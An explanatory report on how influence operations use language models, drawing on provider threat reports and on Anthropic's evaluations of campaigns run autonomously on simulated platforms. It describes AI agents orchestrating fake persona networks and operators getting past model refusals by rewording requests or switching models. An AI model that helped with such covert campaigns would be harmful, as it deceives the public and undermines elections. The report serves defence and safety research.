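# Language models in influence operations: planning, amplification, detection and response

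## What influence operations are and where language models enter them

An influence operation is a covert or deceptive effort to shape an audience's beliefs or behaviour while hiding who is behind it. Governments, domestic politicians and marketing firms hired by clients all run such operations. The practice is older than the internet. In the 1980s, the Soviet Union spread the claim that the United States government had created HIV in a laboratory. Between 2016 and early 2023, Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, and Twitter (now X) removed well over a hundred operations from their services. Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can write fluent text for these operations at very low cost and help the people running them with planning and management.

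*Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations* (Goldstein, Sastry and colleagues, 2023) defines influence operations by method alone, so the message may be true or false and the sender may be anyone. An operation also doesn't have to change minds. Some are meant to stir up people who already agree, and others are meant only to draw attention away from an awkward story by filling the conversation with other material.

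The operator of an influence operation is the person or organisation that runs it. A persona is an invented identity behind a fake account or byline, such as "Alice Donovan", a name under which Russian military intelligence submitted articles to news websites. Astroturfing means making an organised campaign look like spontaneous public opinion. In 2017, for example, fake and repeated comments swamped the US Federal Communications Commission's public consultation on internet rules.

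Coordinated inauthentic behaviour means accounts working together while misleading others about who they are or whether they are connected. The phrase comes from Facebook's rulebook, but Meta's *Inauthentic Behavior* policy uses it more narrowly, for sophisticated cases in which false identities are central and the operators work to evade detection or appear authentic. An earlier version also required that the network mainly seek to manipulate public debate. Meta has dropped that condition, so its takedown counts from different years may not be fully comparable.

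Many forms of persuasion are not influence operations. A campaign group that asks its members to post the same slogan under their own names is coordinating, but it deceives nobody. Advertising is paid persuasion with a visible sponsor. It becomes an influence operation at roughly the point where Meta forbids it, when advertisers use fake assets to deceive people about their identity or about the origin, popularity or purpose of their content. Sharing false content without realising it is false is not an influence operation either. Wardle (2019) calls such content misinformation and reserves "disinformation" for intentional falsehood meant to harm. Someone who believes an operator's story and passes it on is making an honest mistake, even though the operator gains from it.

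In practice, the boundaries of influence operations are unclear. Gleicher (2020), then Facebook's head of security policy, wrote in *Inauthentic Behavior Report* of grey areas between acceptable and deceptive conduct. *Disinformation as Collaborative Work* describes separating orchestrated operations from the organic behaviour of an online crowd as a persistent problem for researchers and platforms. Banning anonymous accounts would not solve this problem. François (2019) argues in *Actors, Behaviors, Content* that a ban would silence vulnerable people who need the protection of anonymity and do little to stop well-funded operators.

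### Actor, behaviour and content

François's paper also supplied the framework that most investigators now use, which divides a campaign into actor, behaviour and content. The actor is whoever knowingly runs the campaign and hides their role in it. Behaviour covers the techniques, from automated accounts to paid engagement, used to make a few people seem like many. Content is the material itself. François observed that American public debate had focused on actors, governments on content, and technology companies on behaviour.

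Suppose this message appears online: "The hospital plan will close our maternity ward. Come to the council meeting on Thursday." If a nurse posts it under her own name, it is ordinary speech. If her union pays to promote it under the union's logo, it is advertising. If a consultancy working secretly for a rival hospital chain posts it from forty accounts with invented local names, it is astroturfing. The wording is identical in all three cases, and may be true in all three. Whether a language model wrote the message does not determine which category it belongs to, since the nurse might have asked a chatbot to correct her grammar.

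Facebook applied the same reasoning in March 2019, when it removed 200 pages, groups and accounts in the Philippines and said it was acting on "their behavior, not the content they posted". Later papers extended the three-part ABC framework. Brookings' *Adding a D to the ABC disinformation framework* proposed distribution as a fourth part, and Pamment's *Crafting an EU Disinformation Framework* added degree and effect.

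### The stages of a campaign

Investigators divide campaigns into stages in different ways. *Phase-based Tactical Analysis of Online Operations* (Nimmo and Hutchins, 2023) lists ten phases and puts acquiring accounts and equipment first, because an operator usually needs accounts before it can study anyone on social media. *IO Factory* (Olejnik, Dong and colleagues, 2026), a simulator of influence campaigns, also uses ten but starts with reconnaissance. Real operators skip stages and return to earlier ones. Six stages are enough to show where a model could help and where it stops being useful.

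Operators start by studying their target audience. According to US prosecutors, the Internet Research Agency, a Russian "troll farm" that employed people to post under false identities, tracked the size of American social media groups, how often they posted and how many comments they drew. A language model can summarise public discussion in such groups, sort it by sentiment, and explain slang or local references. It cannot supply data that a platform keeps private, and someone who knows the place still has to check the summary for errors.

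Choosing a message is even easier to automate, at least in theory, because a model can turn a stated aim into a list of candidate themes. The aim comes from a client or a government. Better drafting does not remove the tendency, noted by Goldstein and colleagues, for people to resist messages that strongly contradict what they already believe.

Preparing accounts or outlets involves costs in the physical world. Models can write biographies and the text of a fake news site, and *Cheap Tricks* (Sadek and Fulde-Hardy, 2025), a study for the network-analysis company Graphika, found that operators were already using AI tools to create personas. But accounts also need email addresses and often phone numbers, and websites need hosting. Nimmo and Hutchins count SIM cards, bank accounts and office buildings among an operation's assets. The Internet Research Agency began in 2013 by renting offices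 in Saint Petersburg.

Language models most plainly replace labour at the publishing stage. Before them, operators short of writers copied and pasted text, and the repetition gave them away. One Russian front outlet, the Inside Syria Media Center, was exposed after its invented journalists began to plagiarise each other. A later Russian operation hired real freelancers who did not know who employed them, and some of them began to investigate.

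Goldstein and colleagues worked out when a model pays for itself. Let *w* be the hourly wage, *H* the number of posts a person can write in an hour, *R* the number a person can review in an hour, *c* the cost of generating one post and *p* the share of generated posts good enough to use. Then *n* usable posts cost

- *n* × *w* / *H* if people write them, and
- (*n* / *p*) × (*c* + *w* / *R*) if a model writes them and people check them.

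When *c* is close to zero, the model is cheaper as long as *R* / *H* is greater than 1 / *p*. If only one generated post in five is usable, a reviewer must check more than five posts in the time it takes to write one. A reviewer who checks twenty in that time cuts the cost to a quarter. This calculation covers only the cost of the text. Accounts, hosting and advertising cost the same either way, so an operation that spends most of its money on those saves much less overall.

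Amplifying means getting the material in front of people. A model can write varied replies so that a cluster of accounts doesn't repeat itself, but it cannot produce real followers. Spamouflage, a long-running Chinese network, typically got no engagement from outside the operation. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a single batch of AI-generated posts, some of which got tens of thousands of views and others almost none. It attributes the difference mainly to factors other than the use of AI, notably the popularity of the posting accounts. An operator without an audience has to buy one, reach one through sympathetic influencers, or hope that a platform's recommender system (the software that selects and orders what each user sees) promotes the post.

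The last stage is reviewing the results. Models are good at office work, and OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes accounts that had ChatGPT generate and polish their internal work reports. But polishing a report doesn't improve the evidence behind it, which is scarce at this stage. Clicks and shares are poor measures of influence, opinions change for many reasons at once, and intelligence agencies have a history of inflating their successes for bureaucratic gain.

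### Writer, planner, orchestrator

A model can play three roles across these stages. As a writer, it produces posts, articles or replies on request. As a planner, it helps work out what the campaign should say, to whom and in what order, and people then carry out the plan. As an orchestrator, it controls what accounts do and when, such as which account replies to which post, and it may or may not write the replies too.

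IO Factory separates planning, orchestration and writing. In the planning phase, a model drafts candidate narratives from a stated objective. A "manager" that never posts reads summaries of the campaign's progress and sends guidance to the operator accounts. For each account, a model call then picks one permitted action, and a separate call writes any text the action needs. The manager and the choice of action together make up orchestration. Because the platform and its citizens are simulated, the design shows that software can divide the work this way, but not whether the campaign would persuade real people. Candid.Technology reported a case of orchestration outside the laboratory, in which Anthropic's model Claude made timing decisions as well as writing content for a commercial service with more than 100 political personas.

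The distinction matters for defence because a safeguard aimed at one role can leave the others open. In one case from OpenAI's February 2026 report, ChatGPT refused to plan a covert campaign against the Japanese prime minister, but it edited status reports on other operations for the same user. Those reports suggested that the campaign went ahead without OpenAI's model.

### The forecast of January 2023

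The report by Goldstein and colleagues was a joint project of OpenAI, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) and the Stanford Internet Observatory. It grew out of a workshop of 30 experts in October 2021 and used the actor, behaviour and content framework to describe what language models might change in influence operations.

| Part of the framework | Expected change | Reasoning |
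|---|---|---|
| Actors | More propagandists, of more kinds | Cheap text makes campaigns attractive to people who could not afford them before |
| Actors | Firms for hire grow in importance | Automating the writing gives them a competitive advantage |
| Behaviour | Larger campaigns | Output no longer depends on the number of writers |
| Behaviour | Existing tactics get cheaper | One example is trying material on one platform before spreading it to others |
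| Behaviour | New tactics appear | Models can generate personal content in real time, as in one-to-one chatbots |
| Content | More credible and persuasive messages | Models make up for an operator's poor grasp of a language or culture |
| Content | Propaganda becomes harder to discover | Fresh wording replaces the copied text that exposed earlier campaigns |

Some of this rested on trials with models that now look primitive. A Harvard medical student had submitted comments written by GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, to a public consultation on Idaho's Medicaid programme, and volunteers could not tell them from comments by people. Researchers also sent more than 30,000 emails to 7,132 US state legislators, half written by students and half by GPT-3, GPT-2's successor. On some topics the legislators replied slightly less often to GPT-3's emails than to the students', and on others there was no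 detectable difference.

The group was highly confident that language models would be useful for influence operations but much less sure how. It presented many of its scenarios as possibilities and listed open questions, including whether governments would invest in models for propaganda and whether norms against such use would form. It also identified four things an operator needs: a capable model, reliable access to it, a way to distribute the output, and an audience that the output affects. Someone can intervene at each of these points, and only the first two concern the model.

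### What each defender can see

Providers, the companies that offer access to a model, see users' requests and the model's responses, which can include plans and internal reports that never become public. They do not automatically see whether anyone published the text, and they see nothing when an operator runs an open-weight model, one whose parameters anyone can download, on its own machines. Platforms see internal account data, such as IP addresses and email domains, but mainly for their own services. Outside investigators can follow public traces across many sites, but they struggle with restricted data and with operations that move into small private groups, as when Iranian agents joined Israeli WhatsApp groups.

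François saw an immense gap between platforms and everyone else. Nimmo and Hutchins are less pessimistic. They note that open-source work sometimes exposes an operation's infrastructure in detail and that no single team has all the insight. They recommend sharing, which providers now do to some extent. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes passing intelligence to authorities and industry partners where appropriate. Even combined evidence can leave gaps. When OpenAI compared its Chinese user's status reports with what was visible online, it found activity "consistent with some of the tactics" in them, but this does not prove that the same people were responsible.

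## What operators have used language models to plan

Most public knowledge of how operators use language models comes from Anthropic and OpenAI reports on accounts they have banned. In most of these cases, operators used the model to write posts and articles or to help with office work. In fewer cases they used it to draft campaign plans, and in one well-documented case they used it to decide, post by post, what a network of fake accounts should do. People always chose the campaign's aim, and often its message and timetable too.

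Besides planning, orchestration and writing, operators in these cases used models for office work, such as translating a proposal or tidying up a report. Many used a model for several of these jobs.

### Planning

In mid-October 2025, a ChatGPT user asked for help with an operation to discredit Sanae Takaichi, a Japanese politician who has since become prime minister. Takaichi had criticised the state of human rights in Inner Mongolia. OpenAI linked the account to a person associated with Chinese law enforcement. The user already had a six-part draft plan to spread negative comments about Takaichi, attack her stance on immigration, exploit discontent over the cost of living, accuse her of far-right leanings, stir up anger about American tariffs, and post favourable comments about life in Inner Mongolia.

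ChatGPT refused, and the user paused. At the end of October, the user returned and asked the model to polish a status report on what was clearly the same campaign. The report followed the structure of the draft but no longer mentioned Inner Mongolia. According to the report, the operation had also asked Japanese influencers for support and launched a set of hashtags.

OpenAI's investigators checked the hashtags and found one of them, which translates roughly as "right-wing symbiont", in small quantities on X, the art site Pixiv and the blogging service Blogspot from late October. Accounts posted it next to memes about Takaichi's supposed far-right links and about tariffs. Hardly anyone saw the material, with single-digit views for the YouTube videos and 108 for the most popular meme on Pixiv. The user said platforms had removed almost 200 of the operation's accounts in the first few days,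 so the investigators probably saw only part of the operation. None of the material they found appeared to come from OpenAI's models.

The refusal kept ChatGPT out of the planning but probably did little to hinder the operators, since the campaign followed most of their own draft. Another model may have helped them. The same user's reports mention experiments with DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5, two Chinese open-weight models, although OpenAI could not confirm this. The case is good evidence that a state-linked operator wanted planning help from a model, but it shows little about how useful such help is, because nobody can compare the campaign that ran with the one ChatGPT might have designed.

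OpenAI found plans without a visible campaign in accounts linked to Rybar, a Russian network whose main Telegram channel has about 1.4 million subscribers. One user asked ChatGPT to translate a list of services that Rybar could offer to unnamed clients, including running accounts on X and Telegram, a bilingual "investigative journalism" website about Africa, paid articles in French-language media and a network of amplifiers. The user also had ChatGPT edit a proposal for what looked like an election interference team, apparently to be sent to an African country, that would recruit local agents and organise large events.

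In other prompts, this user discussed an information campaign about the Democratic Republic of Congo, asked how elections work in Burundi and Cameroon, and sketched options for Madagascar, including inflaming protests on the ground. The most ambitious project had an estimated budget of up to $600,000 a year. OpenAI could not find any activity in Africa that matched the proposals, which were sales documents and may never have found a buyer. ChatGPT seems to have worked mostly on ideas the user already had, so "planning" here is often closer to editing and background research.

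Three Iranian state-aligned operations that Anthropic described in September 2026 used models for much more of their drafting. Each user worked in or for a propaganda institution: the Islamic Culture and Communications Organization, which sits under the culture ministry; a regional Islamic Propaganda Office, which ran a "cognitive warfare" command room from a seminary in Mashhad; and the Bina Cultural Observatory. They used Claude to produce operating manuals, campaign plans, persona systems, target databases, early-warning procedures and schedules for amplifying material. One set of officially branded papers laid out a nine-part portfolio of influence work abroad. Another set was a plan for organising the Supreme Leader's funeral.

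Anthropic judges that this work would otherwise have needed a fully staffed programme office, which seems reasonable given the range of documents. All three operations tied their work to "Jihad al-Tabyin", or explanatory jihad, an Iranian state doctrine under which institutions treat propaganda as a religious and strategic duty. The operators used Claude to turn this doctrine into procedures and paperwork.

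The evidence about who was responsible is fairly strong. The users hid their location from Anthropic's systems, but in their conversations they repeatedly named their institutions and roles. Branded document footers and public sources about the individuals were consistent with this. Anthropic also saw some of the content circulating on Iranian channels. It's harder to know whether anyone followed the manuals, because large organisations write many plans that they never carry out.

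Anthropic traced a platform for manipulating elections in Malaysia to BBS Bilisim Teknolojileri, a technology company in Istanbul that sold clients access to it. The company's developers used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to build planning software that combined census and electoral data with millions of voter records. The software covered all 222 parliamentary constituencies and was meant to find and exploit divisions over race, religion and royalty. Claude also helped build a fake news outlet, dashboards for a network of about a thousand fake accounts on X, and dossiers of invented allegations against an opposition politician and civil society organisations.

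A client of such a platform no longer needs to ask a chatbot for a strategy, because the software already sorts the electorate and counts the results. The company advertised a "military-grade" product, and its dashboard recorded figures in the millions for one senior official's account, but Anthropic could not verify those figures and found no sign that the material had spread into genuine communities. The company also sought a contract with Malaysia's communications regulator, apparently without success.

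Claude refused some of the Malaysian requests in whole or in part, and identified one dossier as material for political defamation. The developers then negotiated milder wording and kept working towards the same capability. In the Takaichi case, by contrast, the user gave up on ChatGPT as a planner after one refusal. The Malaysian case shows a weakness of safeguards that judge one request at a time, which is that most software components look harmless on their own.

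### Orchestration

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering malicious uses of Claude* (2025) describes the clearest case of a model controlling accounts, a commercial service it calls "influence-as-a-service". The operator ran more than 100 fake accounts on X and Facebook for clients in several countries, none of them the United States. Each account had a persona with its own political alignment. When a persona came across another account's post, Claude decided whether it should like, share, comment on or ignore the post, according to the client's political objectives. Claude wrote any comments in the appropriate language. It also wrote prompts for image generators and judged the resulting images.

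These were small decisions, with four options each time, made within limits that people had set. The operator had chosen the clients, and the clients' interests determined the objectives. But doing this job by hand is tedious. Someone has to read what appears in front of a hundred accounts, remember what each invented person believes, and react in character, repeatedly and in more than one language. Automating the writing does not remove that work, which this operator had found a way to give to a language model.

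The accounts engaged with tens of thousands of authentic users, but this figure measures activity, not influence. Nothing went viral, but the operator aimed instead for long-term engagement with moderate political views. Anthropic thought the narratives were consistent with state-affiliated campaigns but did not confirm any link to a state.

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) offers some corroboration. It links an operation that Anthropic had exposed earlier that year, apparently this one, to an actor that OpenAI had disrupted in 2024 under the name "A2Z". The operator had moved to another provider and continued its work.

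By 2026 some operators were storing their instructions in memory files, which an AI agent reads each time it starts work. An agent is a model set up to carry out tasks with little supervision. Anthropic found such files in a network it linked to the People's Mojahedin Organization of Iran (MEK), an exiled opposition movement, and its political front. Members of the network shared an agent platform called "Viktor". Its files held lists of banned words and approved sources, along with rules for managing accounts, and one member loaded the movement's founding doctrine as "strategic base data" for the others to reuse. With these files, the agent could keep producing content without a person directing each session.

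This network also gave the model an unusually active role in conversations. The agent read about 8,400 Telegram posts by a real activist to copy his style, and the operators then used it to hold live political conversations with his contacts. As far as Anthropic knows, the contacts did not know that an AI was involved. An automated pipeline coordinated posting across the network's Instagram accounts, but Claude did not necessarily choose the posting times.

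An operation that Anthropic attributes with high confidence to officials of the United Arab Emirates used a similar file. A single user maintained an AI persona called "Deadshot", whose master doctrine file instructed Claude in hundreds of sessions to help dismantle the Muslim Brotherhood worldwide. The user ran five lines of work at once, including a network of about 300 fake influencer accounts, a front organisation that copied the identity of a real Swiss one, ghost-written testimony for the United Nations Human Rights Council and profiles of 18 members of the European Parliament.

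In both operations, people had decided the strategy and written it in a file that served as a briefing. New staff normally have to learn what the organisation wants, what it must never mention and which sources it trusts, and somebody has to keep checking that they remember. With a shared file, the people producing content don't need to coordinate or even know each other. The MEK-linked network still had plenty of human supervision, with an approval committee and a chain of review from correctors up to managers.

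An influence operation can be highly automated without a model directing it, though the two are easy to confuse. One man in Gaibandha, a district in rural Bangladesh, wrote a program that called Claude for fixed batches of 15 headlines, three invented stories and 15 prompts for image generators, all favouring the Awami League, the party that lost power in 2024. A second script queued finished videos for YouTube, sometimes months ahead. The operation produced at least 1,500 headlines with very little human attention. Claude only wrote the text, while the two simple scripts controlled what the channels did and when.

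### Writing to a finished plan

A Russian-speaking user in Bangui, the capital of the Central African Republic, ran a daily news operation through the radio station Lengo Songo. Anthropic linked the user to Politology, a Russian influence organisation with roots in the Wagner mercenary group. The user gave Claude the topics and the pro-Russian, anti-French talking points, and Claude turned them into scripts, briefings, graphics and posts. Anthropic concluded from the reused templates and standing instructions that most of the planning had taken place offline, before the user sent any prompt.

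The user gave Claude some managerial work at the station. Claude drafted employment contracts that required loyalty to the country's president and to Russia, and wrote criteria for scoring the staff's articles. The user then asked it to recommend which employees to keep and which to dismiss. When Claude pointed out the political weighting in the scores, the user kept the weighting but gave it a neutral label. Claude refused a request to name real people as militants in order to provoke security action against them, and the user switched to claims from anonymous sources.

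A Kenyan operator used the model more narrowly, supplying topics, talking points and hashtags for Claude to turn into batches of 50 posts written to look like the spontaneous views of ordinary people. Many praised the energy minister for stopping a rise in electricity prices. Others claimed that the opposition was falling apart before the 2027 election. Anthropic found that the operator had fully decided the core messages before using Claude, and that the same template was also used, word for word, to advertise shops.

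These two operations used the model in similar ways but had very different results. The Kenyan posts stayed within a cluster of fake accounts and local influencers on one platform, while the Central African material went out every day on FM radio. The results differed because the radio station had real listeners. Russia's Wagner Group had created it in 2017, years before Claude existed. A sophisticated plan from a model would not have given the Kenyan operator such an audience, and the Malaysian platform also lacked one despite its engineering.

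The same division of labour appears in several other operations, which differ mainly in where the plan came from.

| Operation | What people supplied | What the model did |
|---|---|---|
| "Trolling Stone", Argentina (OpenAI) | Instructions sent to a for-hire operator in Pakistan, with a daily quota of posts for each fake account | Wrote articles and comments defending an arrested Russian "cult leader", and helped the operator carry out the instructions |
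| "No Bell", several African countries (OpenAI) | Edits and detailed feedback in Russian, which the user attributed to a manager | Wrote long articles, many of which appeared under the name of an academic who seems not to exist |
| Russian state media pipelines (Anthropic) | News agency material and an existing editorial staff | Rewrote and translated stories, and drafted captions and voiceover scripts |

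Operators may not need a model to find a promising theme. OpenAI's June 2026 report describes China-origin accounts that took up concerns many Americans already had about energy prices and the local effects of data centres. OpenAI found no meaningful spread beyond the operation's own activity.

### Office work

The operators of "Dark Clark", the operation with the widest reach that OpenAI had encountered by October 2026, appeared to use ChatGPT mostly to write reports for their superiors, according to NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026). Generating fake material was a smaller part of their work. They worked from Russia and targeted several Latin American countries, mainly to damage Ukraine's reputation there. OpenAI described the operation that month in *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* and named it after "Mia Clark", one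 of the invented identities involved.

According to the reports, the operators posed as a regional education authority in Peru and emailed schools with instructions to hold events about Ukraine. The events were to feature Stepan Bandera, a Ukrainian nationalist leader whom many Poles revile because his movement sided with the Nazis and killed Poles. Some schools apparently complied and sent back photographs. A Peruvian outlet confirmed that one event took place, and a Polish news report about it led a far-right member of the European Parliament to suggest an entry ban on people who professed support for Bandera.

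The same operators ran a fake research organisation, the Social Research Center, which claimed to study relations between India and Latin America. The local researchers seem to have worked in good faith, unaware that Russians employed them, according to *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026). The centre produced more than 60 articles, many of them original research, according to *OpenAI Disrupts Another Russian Influence Operation With Possible Links to Prigozhin’s Network* (Lautman, 2026).

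Using real researchers was an expensive way to get content when a model could have written it for almost nothing. Another Russian operation used a cheaper method. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (August 2026) described accounts promoting the International Burke Institute, a supposed expert community in Israel. According to Lautman, the institute published copied research and attributed articles to scholars who had not written them. Real researchers had two advantages over generated or copied text, which were that they could interview experts and that anyone who checked on them would find an actual person.

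The operators of Dark Clark used ChatGPT to create fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings, and some of the resulting claims spread widely enough to draw fact-checks and official denials. But impersonating a school authority and planting the story abroad are old techniques. OpenAI thought that Dark Clark and an Iranian operation it exposed at the same time "closely resembled complex influence operations of the pre-AI age", and that AI had made some of the workflows easier.

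Writing help may have mattered more in the Iranian operation. Its operators invented seven journalists and used ChatGPT to polish long articles and pitch them to editors. OpenAI identified nearly 100 articles published or republished under these names in about a dozen outlets, one of which had almost two million Facebook followers. Darren Linvill, who studies online influence operations at Clemson University, told NPR that an Iranian operation would have struggled much more a few years ago to produce text that legitimate outlets would accept. He compared the Russian operators' use of AI to the shortcuts many office workers take, except that it helped get the operators caught.

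Internal reports are valuable to investigators but easy to misread. A report polished by ChatGPT can describe strategy, targets and methods in detail even though the model proposed none of them, so counting every such report as AI planning would greatly overstate how much planning models do.

### How much weight the cases can bear

These cases can't show how often operators use models to plan. Providers choose which cases to publish, and Anthropic says its cases "aren't typical misuse" but the most notable and novel ones. This selection probably makes planning and orchestration look more common than they are, because a user who only wants a translation is less interesting to write about. There is also a bias in the other direction, because careful operators are harder to catch and may use models in ways that no report describes. Providers also have a commercial interest in publishing, since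 a report of a disrupted operation shows both that their product is capable and that their safeguards work.

Operators' own accounts are also unreliable. In Dark Clark, operators exaggerated their successes in reports to superiors and took credit for things other people had done. They also claimed to be behind a fabricated story that the Argentine president had bought Cartier collars for his dogs. Others had previously linked that story to Politology, and OpenAI could not determine whether Dark Clark and Politology were the same organisation.

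Some internal claims, however, are unflattering. The Chinese user in the Takaichi case recorded that their unit had made more than 50,000 posts on over 200 Western platforms, and that fewer than 150 of those posts (under 0.3 per cent) had received more than 300 shares or comments. An admission of failure to superiors is more believable than a boast, and this one fits what OpenAI's investigators could see from outside.

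Independent evidence would help most, but there is little of it. The best comes from *The SVR arms Politology with ChatGPT and Claude* (2026), by the investigative project All Eyes on Wagner. The project obtained two invoices, one for ChatGPT and one for Claude, with a Western name and an address in a residential block in Madrid. It traced them to Artur Tevosyan, a key figure in Politology's work in the Central African Republic. Anthropic says a tip from the project helped start its own review of the operation in Bangui. An invoice alone would show only that somebody had a subscription, but Anthropic could document the use. All Eyes on Wagner did not establish any link between these accounts and Dark Clark.

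Leaked documents from GoLaxy, a Chinese company, are another source that does not depend on a model provider. The documents, which researchers at Vanderbilt University described in 2025, concern an AI system for profiling people and producing propaganda suited to them, so they are relevant to planning as well as writing. As with the Rybar proposals and the Malaysian dashboard, they can show what the company intended or advertised, but not how well the system worked.

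Google, which sees how people use its Gemini models, reported in early 2026 that it had found no breakthrough capability among the operators it tracks. The cases from Anthropic and OpenAI, including the later ones, are broadly consistent with this. In these cases, operators produced plans faster and fewer people did more of the work, but no campaign succeeded because a model had found a strategy that people would have missed. However, none of the three companies would see a plan drafted with an open-weight model on an operator's own computers, and the Chinese user's reports suggest that some teams already run models this way.

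## Testing whether a model can plan and run a campaign

The operators in published cases used models that sometimes refused to help, so these cases don't show what the same models could do if they never refused. Model developers try to find this out before release by telling a model to run a campaign on a simulated platform and checking how much of the job it completes.

An evaluator has to measure a model's ability and willingness separately. If a released model refuses the task in its first reply, the evaluator can't tell how much of it the model could have done. Evaluators therefore measure ability with a helpful-only model, a test version that has had less training to refuse harmful requests. They measure willingness by giving the same task to the version that customers will use.

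A model's ability matters even when the released version refuses, because refusals can fail. They did not stop the developers of the Malaysian election platform, and anyone who downloads an open-weight model can retrain it to refuse less. An ability score is a rough estimate of what an operator would gain when refusals fail. Anthropic describes its helpful-only model as having reduced harmlessness training, so the model may still avoid some steps that it could carry out, which would make the score a little low.

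### The campaign test

Anthropic created its test of autonomous influence campaigns for the release of Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. The model being tested acts as an agent in a mock social media environment, with tools for using the platforms. It must run the whole campaign itself while dealing with moderation and efforts to counter its messages.

There are two scenarios. In the first, a hypothetical user tells the model to run an astroturfing campaign to lower turnout and enthusiasm for a particular candidate. In the second, the user wants it to find demographic divisions in a country and inflame them with emotional messages tailored to each culture. Each scenario has 70 success criteria, and the score is the average share that the model meets.

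| Helpful-only model | Voter suppression | Domestic polarisation |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 59.5% (about 42 of 70) | 42.1% (about 29 of 70) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 54.4% (about 38) | 33.7% (about 24) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 41.8% (about 29) | 34.0% (about 24) |

Mythos Preview's score of 59.5 per cent means that it met about 42 of the 70 criteria on average, not that a campaign it ran would succeed 59.5 per cent of the time. A model could meet many of the criteria by writing good posts and keeping careful statistics, but still lose all its accounts in the first week and reach nobody.

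To turn the score into a chance of success, one would need to know which criteria are essential and how often the model meets all of them in the same run. Suppose a campaign needs five things to go right and the model manages each 60 per cent of the time. All five go right in about 8 per cent of runs (0.6⁵) if they are independent, and in 60 per cent if they always succeed or fail together. The system card, the safety report that Anthropic publishes with each model, does not list the criteria or explain how they relate, so the same average score could correspond to either figure.

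Anthropic judged that Mythos Preview needed substantial human direction for most operational steps and could not manage personas and networks effectively, coordinate the delivery of content or carry out social engineering at scale. Independent external evaluators, whom the card does not name, got consistent results. The missing abilities are mostly the ones needed to orchestrate a campaign, which suggests that many of the model's points came from planning and writing.

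The fully trained models completed close to 0 per cent of the same tasks because they generally refused from the start. In a public summary, *An update on our election safeguards* (2026), Anthropic said that without safeguards only Mythos Preview and the slightly later Opus 4.7 had completed more than half the tasks. This fits the system card only if one averages the two scenarios, which gives 50.8 per cent for Mythos Preview and about 44 per cent for Opus 4.6. In the polarisation scenario alone, Mythos Preview completed well under half the tasks.

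### The harder version

Three months later, Anthropic made the test harder because, according to its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, the defences of real platforms and the methods of real operators had both become more sophisticated. The model must now find phone numbers and email addresses before it can create accounts, and it can read replies to its posts. In some runs the operator changes the campaign's objective halfway through, and the simulated platforms ban accounts and limit how often they can post.

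The old test varied how much the platform resisted. The new one has three difficulty levels that instead vary the size of the campaign, through the number of personas, the choice of platforms and the campaign's length. Each campaign lasts several simulated weeks. Anthropic runs each scenario eight times at each level, up from three, and reports the median score out of 32 at the hardest level.

| Helpful-only model | Voter suppression (of 32) | Domestic polarisation (of 32) |
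|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 21.0 | 24.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 18.5 | 22.0 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 24.0 | 23.5 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 23.5 | 26.0 |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 29.5 | 28.5 |

These scores are not comparable with the earlier percentages because the environment, the marking scheme and the type of average are all different. Mythos 5.1 got 92 per cent of the available points in the first scenario, but this does not show an improvement over Mythos Preview's 59.5 per cent. Scores within the table can be compared more safely, although each is based on only eight runs, so a half-point gap between two models means very little. Mythos 5.1's lead over Mythos 5, at least five points in both scenarios, is harder to attribute to chance.

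Anthropic's conclusions changed along with the scores. In April, it wrote that Mythos Preview needed human direction for "most operational steps". In July, it wrote that Opus 5 would need human direction for "many operational steps" and was still well below what an autonomous operation requires. In September, it wrote that the helpful-only Mythos 5.1 "demonstrates operational capability in running influence campaigns", but that nobody had established how effective the model would be against real people.

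The September wording comes from an attempt to apply the formal thresholds in Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework, which sets out how the company meets its legal obligations on AI risk. The framework defines two tiers of harmful manipulation. A model reaches Tier 1 if it can automate more than half of the infrastructure steps in a campaign that would normally require several sophisticated actors. To reach Tier 2, it must be able to run a deceptive operation from beginning to end, with systematic targeting and less than 10 per cent human oversight. It must also be able to build relationships and exploit trust by itself, and to change a person's beliefs over a long period without the person noticing.

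Mythos 5.1 scored within the range that Anthropic associates with Tier 2, but the company classified the result as inconclusive for two reasons. First, the model scored at or near the simulation's maximum score, so the test could no longer clearly distinguish levels of ability near the threshold. Second, Claude simulated the campaign's targets, but part of the Tier 2 definition concerns things that can only happen to people, such as coming to trust someone.

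The second reason is much better than the first. If a test has become too easy, that is a good reason to build a harder one, as Anthropic says it is doing, but it is not evidence that the model falls short. The simulation now gives little reason to think that Mythos 5.1 could not do the practical work of running accounts. But even a very high score cannot show whether the model could win people's trust and change their beliefs.

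Later in September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 placed that model's helpful-only version above Opus 5 and slightly below Mythos 5.1. Anthropic released an upgraded Mythos in November (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026), so the September scores are probably best treated as a minimum for what its strongest models can do.

All the models in both tables are Anthropic's own, so the results don't show whether Claude is better or worse at this than its competitors. Other institutions approach the problem differently. OpenAI removed persuasion from the risks covered by its Preparedness Framework in April 2025 and left it to usage rules and investigations of misuse. Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework in September 2025. The UK government's AI Security Institute has run large trials of whether chatbots change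 people's political opinions. These trials involve real people, unlike Anthropic's test, but they don't require a model to keep a network of accounts running.

### Whether released models refuse

The near-zero result for trained models comes from an easy case, because the user in both scenarios openly asks for something Anthropic calls a clear violation of its rules. Operators are often less direct, so separate tests measure refusals over a wider range of requests.

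The simplest of these tests consists of 600 single messages about elections, based on how people talk to Claude. Half are harmful, such as attempts to get election misinformation, and half are legitimate, such as requests for campaign material or civic education. The legitimate half is necessary because a model that refused everything would get a perfect score on the harmful half but be useless to an honest candidate. In April 2026, Anthropic reported that Opus 4.7 responded appropriately to 100 per cent of the messages and Sonnet 4.6 to 99.8 per cent, which is one mistake in 600.

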